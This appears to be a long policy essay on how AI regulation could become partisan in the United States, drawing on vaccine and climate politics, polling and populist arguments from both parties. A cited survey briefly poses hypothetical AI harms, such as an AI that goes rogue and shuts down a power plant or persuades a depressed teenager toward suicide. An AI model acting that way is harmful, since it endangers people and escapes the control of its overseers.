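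Cues and populist attitudes are easier to separate as explanations in the United States. Populism could have widened the party gap from 14 points to 49 only if it had grown mostly among Republicans or begun to influence mostly their views, and something else would have to explain either change. Cues better explain the split between the parties, while populist attitudes better explain differences within each party.

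### Populist votes and vaccine doubts in Europe

Kennedy (2019), in *Populist politics and vaccine hesitancy in Western Europe*, seemed to find strong evidence that populism drives distrust of vaccines. He compared 14 countries, using populist parties' vote share in the 2014 European Parliament elections and a 2015 survey of about 1,000 people in each country. Where populist parties won more of the vote, more people said vaccines were unimportant (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match) or ineffective (0.72). The correlation with the belief that vaccines are unsafe was weaker (0.50) and narrowly missed statistical significance.

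A correlation between countries can't show that populist voters are the ones who doubt vaccines. In France, 41 percent of people doubted that vaccines were safe, while the National Front, the only French party on Kennedy's list, won 24.9 percent of the vote. Even if every National Front voter doubted vaccines, another 16 percent of the population must have doubted them without voting for the party. The overlap could be large, small or nonexistent. Researchers call the mistake of inferring individual behavior from group averages the ecological fallacy.

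Kennedy acknowledges that 14 countries are too few for a statistical model that controls for other causes. He also cites a British poll that compares individuals rather than countries. In that poll, 28 percent of supporters of the anti-EU party UKIP thought the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was unsafe, compared with 6 percent of the general population.

In *The politics of vaccine hesitancy in Europe*, Stoeckel, Carter and colleagues (2022) repeated Kennedy's country-level analysis with 2019 data from 28 countries and found a correlation of only 0.13, which could easily be chance. For Kennedy's 14 countries alone, the correlation was 0.44, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 0.79. They also measured hesitancy with different questions from Kennedy's. Their result makes the country-level link look fragile, but it doesn't show that Kennedy's result was wrong for 2014.

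Their survey of 27,524 individuals is more informative. People who welcomed, or at least didn't mind, the rise of parties protesting against traditional elites were more hesitant about vaccines, while whether people placed themselves on the left or the right made little difference. The gap in hesitancy between people who most trusted the internet for vaccine information and those who most trusted health professionals was about five times the gap between people with and without anti-elite views.

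Stoeckel and colleagues conclude that a general loss of trust in institutions leads people both to doubt vaccines and to vote for populist parties, though one survey can't establish that the loss of trust came first. They also found a small role for the parties themselves. False beliefs about vaccines were associated with slightly more hesitancy in countries where populist parties were strong.

Stecula and Mark Pickup surveyed 1,009 US adults in late March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Populism and conservative media linked to COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs* (Dolan, 2021) reports that nearly half agreed that China had developed the virus as a bioweapon, and 38 percent agreed that governments and drug companies were holding back a vaccine. Populist attitudes strongly predicted both beliefs after the researchers controlled for party, education and income. People who believed a vaccine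 was being held back also took fewer precautions, such as wearing masks, but those who believed the virus was a bioweapon did not.

Populism was about equally common in both parties but took different forms. Republicans scored higher on distrust of experts, and Democrats scored higher on hostility to elites. If that is still true, attacks on AI companies may appeal more to populist Democrats, and attacks on AI scientists may appeal more to populist Republicans.

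None of this rules out the possibility that voters took cues from party leaders. Many Republican leaders first dismissed the coronavirus and then took it seriously, and Republican opinion moved with them. When the two parties' messages later diverged, their voters' opinions did too. Stecula and Pickup questioned people before most of this happened.

### Two vaccines, two routes into schools

The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine and the hepatitis B vaccine each protect against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer. American states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school with almost no dispute. Legislators in dozens of states proposed requiring the HPV vaccine too, but succeeded in only one.

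Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, blames the way each vaccine reached the public. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for boys and girls in the 1990s. Legislatures had long ago delegated decisions about school vaccine requirements to public health boards, which then added the hepatitis B vaccine to the lists of required vaccines. Most parents heard about it from their pediatrician.

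Merck wanted to establish its HPV vaccine, Gardasil, before a rival arrived. It sought fast-track approval, at first only for girls and women, and received it in 2006. It then paid for a national campaign to persuade state legislatures to require the vaccine. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) describes how Merck gave its lobbying work to Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. Merck also agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered that schoolgirls receive the vaccine. Reporters found out about the money, the Texas legislature overturned the order, and Merck gave up the campaign. Religious conservative groups had said beforehand that they wouldn't oppose the vaccine as long as it wasn't compulsory.

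Kahan explains the divide by cultural cognition, the tendency to adopt the view of a risk that is common in one's own group. In experiments, people with traditional views of gender and a strong belief in individual choice saw more danger in the HPV vaccine than egalitarians did, and balanced scientific information widened the difference. But both groups gave great weight to public health experts, and the disagreement disappeared when they formed the same impression of what the experts thought. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain a risk, as long as the two sides don't already rely on different experts.

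In 2013, 33 percent of adolescent girls had completed the HPV vaccine series, but hepatitis B coverage had been 90 percent during the HPV fight. These figures exaggerate the difference in trust, because schools required the hepatitis B vaccine and mostly didn't require the HPV vaccine. The vaccines also differed in more than how they were introduced, since the HPV vaccine was at first only for girls. But Rhode Island offers some support for Kahan's view. In 2015, after most legislatures had refused to require the HPV vaccine, the state required it for seventh-graders through the ordinary administrative process.

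### Make America Healthy Again in government

When Kahan wrote, childhood vaccination wasn't a party issue. Coverage for measles, whooping cough and polio had been about 90 percent or higher for more than a decade, and fewer than 1 percent of children had received no vaccines. He warned commentators against lumping vaccine refusal with climate denial as "distrust in science", because doing so might teach people to treat vaccine refusal as a party position.

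Vaccines became a party issue by another route. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, endorsed Trump in the 2024 election and became his health secretary. His Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement brought vaccine opponents, wellness enthusiasts and people angry about pandemic rules into Trump's coalition. *MAHA activists warn Trump could lose their support over glyphosate order* (Douglas, 2026) reports that Trump has since adopted some of the movement's priorities, such as reducing the number of recommended childhood vaccines and promoting whole foods in new dietary guidelines. Republican leaders themselves now signal skepticism about vaccines, so the theory predicts that their voters' confidence in vaccines will fall further behind Democrats'.

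The movement has quarreled with the administration mainly over pesticides. MAHA supporters distrust chemical companies as well as drug companies, but chemical and farm businesses have long been part of the Republican coalition. In February 2026 Trump ordered more domestic production of glyphosate, a weedkiller that many MAHA activists believe causes cancer. The secretary backed him despite having criticized such chemicals for years. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s ‘MAHA’ Blitz Loses Momentum as Midterm Dilemmas Grow* (2026), the order came on top of a historic measles outbreak and doubts about the administration's vaccine plans.

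The administration then supported Bayer, which makes glyphosate, in a Supreme Court case over whether people could sue the company in state courts for not warning them about cancer. Many of the speakers at an April protest outside the court were the secretary's old allies, according to OPB's *The MAHA movement is mad about the weedkiller glyphosate and Trump's EPA* (2026). Bayer says regulators around the world have found glyphosate safe. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that one MAHA podcaster compared the administration's reversal to finding out about a husband's affair.

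In *MAHA flexes political might ahead of midterm elections*, Quarshie (2026) reports that activists also objected when the tobacco company Reynolds American gave $5 million to a super PAC that Trump backed. By October, in *The fight for MAHA's soul*, Lim (2026) thought the MAHA movement had delivered voters but was beginning to splinter.

The activists' rebellion is hard to explain with a simple theory of party cues, because both the president and their own leader told them to accept glyphosate and they refused. But activists aren't typical voters, and they had opposed the chemical long before Trump took a side. Cues move people less when they already have a firm opinion, as Tesler found with evolution.

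*MAHA's Future Uncertain Following Midterm Blowout and Kennedy "Betrayal"* (Bragman, 2026) reports that 24 MAHA candidates lost in the November 2026 midterm elections. Republicans in general did badly, so it is hard to judge MAHA from this number without also knowing how many of its candidates won and how other Republicans did in similar seats. Raw Story's *MAHA devotees 'without a home'* (2026) cites Politico's judgment that MAHA's alliance with Trump was going through its most difficult period yet.

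Blaming drug companies and health agencies caused the alliance few problems while it was out of power. In office, it had to decide which pesticides farmers could use, and any decision would anger somebody in the coalition. Just before the vote, Aronoff (2026) asked in *Are MAHA's Contradictions Finally Ripping It Apart?* whether Republicans could keep both petrochemical executives and people worried about microplastics. Republicans face a similar choice between technology investors and MAGA populists over AI.

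### How AI compares

| | Climate change | Vaccines | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert consensus | Strong that people cause warming | Strong that the benefits of routine childhood vaccines outweigh the risks | Weak on how likely a catastrophe is |
| Experts and industry | Often opposed, since energy companies funded doubt | Mostly on the same side | On both sides, since many experts work for AI companies and the companies disagree about regulation |
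| Visibility of harm | Slow, and hard to see in any single event | Outbreaks are visible, but successful vaccines hide the disease | Job losses and harm to children are visible; a catastrophe is still a forecast |
| Who bears the cost | Energy producers and consumers | Parents, who must accept a small risk to their own child | AI developers first, then perhaps their customers and smaller rivals |
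| Which party moved first | Democrats, in support of action | On HPV, a Republican governor ordered the shots; on childhood vaccines, a Republican administration cut the recommended list | Neither clearly, as Republicans lead on both sides |

The last row gives supporters of AI safety policy the most reason for hope. With Bannon and Hawley opposing Trump on state AI laws, Republican voters get no single cue on AI. This could change quickly if AI safety became identified with one party's politician, as climate change did with Al Gore. A Democratic presidential candidate who made it a signature issue would draw attention to it but might drive away Republican voters, even if everything the candidate said was accurate. A Republican champion might likewise drive away Democratic voters.

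Merkley and Stecula cite research in which statements by Republican leaders that agreed with climate science reduced denial among Republican voters. Conservatives who support AI testing would probably do more to persuade other conservatives than another statement from scientists would.

Climate campaigners' most familiar argument was that nearly all independent scientists agreed and that the fossil fuel industry had paid to spread doubt. Supporters of AI safety policy can't make either claim, because experts disagree about AI and some of the loudest warnings come from the AI industry.

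For that reason Merck may be a closer parallel than the oil companies. It lobbied for a rule that had good medical reasons and would have made the company a lot of money, and the rule lost support when Merck's role became known. Anthropic's draft bill is open to the same suspicion. Merck wanted states to require its product, whereas Anthropic's bill would impose duties on Anthropic itself. But opponents can say that a rich company will bear those duties more easily than its smaller competitors, so hiding Anthropic's role would be a mistake.

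Testing rules require nothing directly of ordinary voters, which should make AI safety policy easier to promote than a carbon tax or a school vaccine mandate. Nobody has to pay more for gasoline or take a child for an injection, so populist opponents have less to resent unless the rules raise prices or take away a product people like. The benefits are harder to demonstrate because nobody has experienced the worst harm. Supporters have to ask voters either to trust a forecast or to care about smaller harms that call for different laws.

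Kahan's quiet route is harder to copy for AI testing. The health boards already had legal authority when the hepatitis B vaccine arrived, but supporters of AI testing would first need Congress to give a public body similar power over AI models. Winning 60 Senate votes probably requires public attention, which Merkley and Stecula warn tends to turn a scientific question into a party one. If the law passed, specialists could settle many of the details without news coverage, but voters who distrust experts might object to leaving those decisions to specialists.

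## What voters want from AI regulation and how firm their views are

Most Americans think the government should do more to regulate AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two online surveys by the center, one of 1,330 adults from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and one of 1,320 adults from June 16 to July 19. Each has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. In the second survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 percent said about the right amount, and 8 percent said too much. Eighty percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said it had done too little.

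Many people who like AI agree. In the first survey, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in May, 43 percent of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country said the government had done too little, and only 4 percent said it had done too much. These figures are rough because the group had just 84 people.

The surveys also asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm. Majorities expected harm to privacy (69 percent), children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). Catastrophic risk wasn't on the list, but Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that in a separate poll, 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity.

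People who fear AI don't necessarily want to get rid of it. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 percent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong no matter what its benefits.

People may ask for both safety and innovation if a survey lets them, so Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made respondents choose. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal randomly combined an aim (safety or innovation), a source (governments or technology firms) and a scope (national or international). Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, where the federal government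 has put innovation first.

### How firm the answers are

Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share saying "too little" rose by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose more, from 49 to 61 percent, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 percent. Opposition rose from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats. The increase was about the same among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who took part can't explain it.

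Annenberg also calculated test–retest correlations, which compare each person's two answers to the same question. The correlation for data centers was 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. Spring answers therefore accounted for about 30 percent (0.55 squared) of the variation in summer answers. That is a lot of change for four months. Some people changed their minds, and others probably had no settled view and picked a different answer the second time.

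The public as a whole became more hostile to data centers, and individuals also changed places relative to one another. If every respondent had moved one step toward opposing data centers, the correlation would still have been 1.

Opinions about AI's overall effect on the country were firmer, with a correlation of 0.64, nearly as high as the 0.66 for how often people said they used AI, a question about their own behavior. Annenberg published no correlation for the regulation question. The total hardly changed, but that would also have happened if equal numbers of people had switched in each direction.

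People also seem less sure who should act on AI than whether more should be done. Only 1 percent were unsure whether the government had done too little, but 33 percent were unsure when the first survey asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead.

Opinion also looks more partisan when a question names politicians. The first survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On regulating AI, 73 percent of Democrats said better and 68 percent of Republicans said worse. AI was still the least partisan of the eight issues, and 24 percent of respondents thought the two would have done about the same, compared with 11 percent on the economy. These answers partly measure what people think of Harris and Trump, but they suggest how voters might see AI policy if the parties took clear sides.

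Firm opinions matter less to politicians if voters care more about other things. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) quotes a comment on a survey by the political analyst David Shor in which AI ranked 29th among Americans' most important issues. The commenter points out that Americans have disliked social media for ten years without much happening in politics. A voter can sincerely want more AI regulation and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

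### The federal-or-state puzzle

In the first Annenberg survey, 52 percent of respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, and 15 percent wanted the states to. Support for state leadership was as low among Republicans as among Democrats. These results seem to favor supporters of preemption.

Polls on federal preemption of state AI laws find large majorities or pluralities against it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports a June 2025 poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024. The institute's *Poll* reports nearly the same result from that November. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reports a similar finding from 1,022 voters in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*.

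| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring 2026 | Which level of government should "take the lead" | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | A law from Congress to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | Oppose 55%, support 18%, not sure 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Blocking state AI regulation through a military spending bill | Oppose 57%, support 19%, not sure 24% |
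| Common Sense Media, 2025 | A ten-year block on state regulation in the budget bill | Oppose 59% |

The results need not conflict, because people can want the federal government to lead without wanting the states to stop. If the same 100 people had answered both the Annenberg question and the June 2025 question, with 52 wanting federal leadership and 55 opposing blocking the states, at least seven would hold both views. The real overlap is probably much larger, because 73 percent in the Common Sense poll wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Americans are used to this arrangement from other policies, such as the minimum wage.

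The preemption questions also describe blocking state laws but not replacing them with federal rules. Someone who opposes a ten-year gap in regulation might accept a strict national law that overrode weaker state ones. Supporters of preemption say they intend this, but none of the questions in the table measures how voters would respond to it.

Both sponsors of the preemption polls opposed preemption. The Institute for Family Studies used fairly plain wording in its poll, and its bias is easier to see in how it described the results. It announced majorities against preemption "across parties", but only 43 percent of Trump voters were opposed in November. That was a clear lead over the 25 percent in favor, but not a majority. The other 32 percent were unsure, and either side could still have persuaded them.

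Common Sense also asked a more leading question, which said that a ban on state laws could weaken online protections for children and teenagers. On this question, 70 percent of respondents sided with the states, compared with 59 percent on the plainer one. Among Republicans, the figures were 68 and 50 percent. The questions differed in other ways too, so the child safety argument may not explain the whole difference, but the results suggest that many Republicans favor state AI laws because of child safety.

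### Experts, politicians and everyone else

Pew Research Center (2025) put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. The experts were far more optimistic. Fifty-six percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Seventy-three percent of experts and 23 percent of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs. About half of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts.

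The typical AI expert is less worried about AI than the typical voter, which is awkward for campaigners who ask voters to listen to the experts. The eminent scientists who warn of extinction are not typical of their field. But an expert can expect AI to do good overall and still think that a small chance of catastrophe justifies strict rules. Pew found that the two groups had similar views on regulation. 58 percent of the public and 56 percent of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough than that it would go too far.

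Other studies find a similar gap between well-placed people and everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who were highly educated, had high incomes and held professional or managerial jobs with the rest of their sample. Both groups preferred safety to innovation, but the well-placed group did so less strongly. It also had a stronger preference for letting governments, rather than technology firms, write the rules.

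Politicians seem to differ from voters too. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians and the Public* surveyed 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. Politicians most often expected AI to help workers do their jobs and favored long-term policies, while citizens more often expected it to replace workers and wanted protection from short-term harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the makeup of the two groups. A local politician who promises retraining in ten years may therefore fail to address constituents' worries about next year.

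In Pew's survey, 62 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The experts Pew surveyed were only slightly more trusting. When Lundgren and Tallberg made Americans choose between government authorities and technology firms, respondents preferred government authorities.

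This distrust doesn't always extend to specialists. *California AI Compass* reports that many Californians fear the AI industry has already captured their legislators, and sums up their message as "Speak with experts, not lobbyists." Bertsou and Caramani similarly found that people with populist attitudes often want more expertise in politics.

### Populist attitudes and the choice of message

There is little direct evidence on whether populists want more or less AI regulation. A good study would measure populism with a scale like the ones Mede and Peresman used and ask the same people about AI rules. The closest evidence is Lundgren and Tallberg's finding, across seven countries, that neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation. People who thought AI was risky were more supportive, as were people who knew more about it.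 This suggests that support for regulation extends to people who distrust institutions, although people can distrust the government without believing that a corrupt elite runs it.

In *Trust, experience, and innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed American adults and found that the factors related to their concern about AI included general trust in science, experience with chatbots, and whether they preferred precaution to unrestricted innovation. This does not show whether voters who think scientists are corrupt would reject a testing law because scientists had proposed it.

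More evidence exists on messages, though it mostly measures which ones people agree with, not which ones change their minds. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in six mostly Republican states. Respondents read five statements about AI by well-known people without being told who made them.

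| Source of the statement | Its argument | Voters who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must exercise moral judgment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI harms working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

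Hawley's openly populist statement did better than all three favorable ones, but the pope's, which blames nobody, did better still. The statements differ in tone, length and subject, so populism alone can't explain the gap. The pope's view that engineers should have morals, for example, is quite easy to agree with.

None of the five statements warned of catastrophe, but Toscano and Stone also asked whether AI companies should face major fines or penalties in several situations, some of them close to catastrophic. Seventy percent said yes if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43 percent said yes if it gave a student bad study help. Voters apparently want both to protect children and to prevent disasters. But the question asked them to assume that the harm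 had happened, so it doesn't show whether they would find the disasters as believable as the harm to children in a campaign advertisement.

The survey also included a randomized experiment. Each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to support the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates in strongly Republican states, even among Republican-leaning voters, but not nationally.

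Toscano and Stone conclude that no pro-AI position wins votes, but in their own results, Republican-leaning voters in Democratic states favored Republican candidates who supported preemption. They also warn that people are poor judges of what would change their vote. The institute opposes preemption, which is another reason for caution, although it published its results in enough detail to show the exception.

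The experiment varied candidates' positions and measured support for the candidates. A test of party cues would instead keep a policy the same, vary which party's leaders endorsed it, and measure support for the policy. Merkley and Stecula ran this kind of experiment on climate science, and a similar one on AI testing would be very useful to anyone deciding which politicians should sponsor a bill.

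### Political orientation in Britain, Germany and Spain

Whether right-wing voters are less keen on AI rules depends on the country and the question. In a British survey reported in *BSA 42* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), 76 percent of the most left-wing third of respondents and 70 percent of the most right-wing third said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers accounted for income, education and other characteristics. Income and digital skills mattered more than politics.

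The British left and right both wanted laws to govern AI, but they differed more over particular uses of it. On a scale from −3 to +3, people on the right gave AI that decides who qualifies for welfare a score of 0.2, while people on the left gave it −0.6.

Support was even higher in Germany, where about 90 percent of the 1,506 people in a June 2023 telephone survey wanted legal requirements for AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), which analyzed the survey, estimates support at 94 percent among people who intended to vote for left-wing parties, 88 percent among right-wing voters and 84 percent among everyone else, including nonvoters. People's opinions of the European Union's planned AI law predicted their support better than their voting intentions did. Those opinions depended heavily on whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable,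 as about 70 percent did at least to some extent. This fear, the one most like the AI safety faction's, was therefore already common among Germans in 2023 and was associated with wanting stricter rules.

At least one part of ideology, people's views on the free market and the role of the state, seems to matter more in Spain. Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues (2026), in *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain*, found that these views were the main predictor of support for AI rules. People with authoritarian attitudes were less supportive. The researchers had expected the opposite, citing the British study, but authoritarians in that study were also less likely than libertarians to choose laws and regulations (67 versus 77 percent). They conclude that Spaniards accept AI regulation partly as technocratic policy from the European Union, a basis for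 support that few American politicians would want to promote.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between ideology and support for regulation when they combined their seven countries, which included Britain and Germany but not Spain. They measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which is similar to the measure that mattered most in Spain. The Spanish result may be particular to Spain, or combining very different countries may have masked links that exist in some of them.

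By comparison, the 22-point gap between American Democrats and Republicans in the second Annenberg survey looks large, but part of it may come from the wording. The survey asked whether the government has done too little, and Republicans who say yes are criticizing an administration they support. The poll in the Cobb County Courier asked instead whether the government should strictly regulate AI. It found Democrats and Republicans "of one mind", with 58 percent of all respondents in favor. American voters may be about as united as British voters on whether AI needs rules, and divided mainly over whether Trump has provided enough of them.

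Democrats and Republicans are more clearly divided over international rules. In a May 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, and about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. A safety campaign that asks for a treaty will probably lose Republicans who would have accepted a domestic testing law.

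### Whether politicians could divide voters over jobs

Jobs are a likely subject for politicians who want to make AI a partisan issue. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues argue in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2026) that AI's political future depends on whom people expect to win and lose from it. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, wages, hiring and the demand for workers' skills, then grouped them by their pattern of answers using a statistical method called latent class analysis.

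*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) describes four groups with different expectations of AI. "Complementers" think AI will help workers do their jobs, and "substituters" think it will replace them. "Skeptics" doubt that it will have the promised effects, and "uncertains" don't know. Substituters were more likely to favor taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. More generally, people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and these beliefs already followed party lines. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions.

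The word "easily" goes further than the evidence. The study found divisions that a politician could use, but it didn't test whether using them works by exposing people to a politician's message. YouGov also ran the survey in November 2023, before most Americans had heard a party leader say much about AI. Dolan (2026) points out in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that attitudes could shift as people gain experience with the technology.

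Northeastern University describes an experiment by Magistro and colleagues in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians considered job losses caused either by AI or by companies moving work abroad. Retraining was by far the most popular response across party lines. A politician looking for broad agreement could propose it, although it would not make AI models safer.

Substituters' fears are more useful to a politician who wants a fight. *Artificial Debates* predicts that an opportunistic political force will notice those fears and build a radical movement around them that goes well beyond careful regulation. The movement might not be for AI safety, or even about AI. Substituters favor limits on both immigration and AI, so a politician could offer either one to a worker who is afraid for her job.

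## The anti-elite case for regulating AI

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders asked readers of the New York Times whether "a handful of billionaires" would determine humanity's future "with virtually no democratic input". Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, quote the question and share the concern, though they prefer other remedies. (This Sanders is Nathan, not the senator.)

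The question contains most of an argument that politicians on the left and right now make:

1. A few very rich people own and direct the companies that build AI.
2. Everyone else will bear most of the losses.
3. The public never agreed to this.
4. The government must therefore restrain the owners.

The conclusion also depends on the government being able and willing to restrain the companies on the public's behalf, though speakers seldom state this assumption. The details of each step vary between versions of the argument.

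| Version | Who is building AI | What the public loses | Why consent is missing | What the government should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationalist right | "Tech barons" who want to escape human limits | Jobs, personal data, self-rule | Unelected elites experiment on the public | Inspect or approve powerful models; reserve some jobs for people |
| Left | Billionaire "oligarchs" | Jobs, privacy, affordable electricity, perhaps human survival | Voters had no say | Pause AI development; take public ownership |
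| Religious | People trying to make a god | Humanity's special place in creation | Often beside the point, since consent would not make it right | Keep humans in charge; forbid superhuman AI |
| Parents | Companies that profit from children's attention | Children's safety | Parents didn't know what chatbots were telling their children | Require testing; make companies liable |

### Hawley, Bannon and Greene

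Senator Josh Hawley gave the fullest nationalist version of this case in a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference. He began by comparing the leaders of Silicon Valley to Gilgamesh, the mythical king who searched for a plant that would make him immortal. He said many of them believe in transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to outgrow the limits of the body and mind. In extracts his office published in *ICYMI* (2025), he argued that this ideal "rejects the common man's worth" and that AI threatens ordinary people's liberty.

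Hawley predicted that self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work almost instantly, though he gave no evidence that it would happen so fast. He also said technology companies had learned nearly everything about their users "entirely without" their consent. His remedies included letting only humans drive cars and trucks, giving people property rights in their data, and having the government inspect all of the most advanced AI systems.

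Hawley also said that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". This concession strengthens his argument, because a trucker who loses his job to AI is harmed whether or not the engineers who built it are transhumanists. But it also makes his long attack on the engineers' beliefs unnecessary.

Bannon's argument relies much more on the motives of the people building AI. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) quotes him calling Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", although he named only three. He said AI's builders wanted eternal life, money and power. He was also fighting Musk for influence over Trump at the time, and Salon suggests that AI may have been part of that fight.

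In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the signers objected to letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public. Humans First, which organized the letter, compared AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls strictly. According to Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*, many of the signers were pastors. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* adds that one signer came from the Future of Life Institute, so the AI safety faction also took part in this populist letter.

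In June 2025, Greene discovered that a budget bill she had voted for contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. "We have no idea what AI will be capable of," she wrote in a post quoted by the Washington Examiner, adding that tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous. She also told Salon that the moratorium was "not what President Trump ran on". Without relying on a theory about Silicon Valley, she was making an ordinary democratic argument about consent: people had voted for border security and cheaper energy, and Congress was about to give them something else.

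### Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez

For Sanders, the main question is ownership. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published in the New York Times, he asked who would "own and control" the future that AI creates. His proposal goes further than Hawley's inspections because public ownership would change who owns the companies as well as what the owners may do.

Sanders relies partly on polls to show that the public has not consented. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, his piece in the Wall Street Journal, cites a Quinnipiac survey in which only 5 percent of Americans thought that people and organizations representing their interests were leading AI development. That is very low, but it measures whether people feel represented, not whether they consent. Some of the other 95 percent may have had no opinion, or may not expect a private company to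 represent them.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who sponsored a data center moratorium bill with Sanders, talks more about harms that have already happened. In her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she began with surveillance by the federal immigration agency and sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children. At an earlier press conference, reported in Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal* (2026), she asked for an approach that put "prosperity for the many over exorbitant profits for the very few". A listener could accept all of this and still believe that AI will never become much more capable than it is now.

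### Religious objections

Joe Allen, a writer who has worked on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the AI industry's project was "among the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could take up. Allen objects to making an image of the human mind and then making something greater, "a de facto God". Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gives a gentler evangelical version of the argument, saying that God created people in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing should supersede them.

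Someone who believes this has a reason to oppose superhuman AI even if it is safe, every voter has approved it and nobody has lost a job. The objection doesn't depend on the builders' wealth, so a public university that made a rival to humanity would be equally at fault. The religious objection therefore connects to the anti-elite argument mostly through claims about pride. Hawley combines the two when he says that people are "creatures—not gods" and that technologists have refused to accept this.

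Believers also disagree about how much to restrict AI. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted the AI revolution to continue, "accelerating responsibly". One of them, the pastor Jeff Grenell, told Woolf that he lets his students use AI to outline a sermon but not to write it. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, separates "spiritual" worries about building a god from "material" ones about water, electricity and jobs. A law requiring AI testing could satisfy the ministers, but probably no test would satisfy Allen.

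### Parents and chatbots

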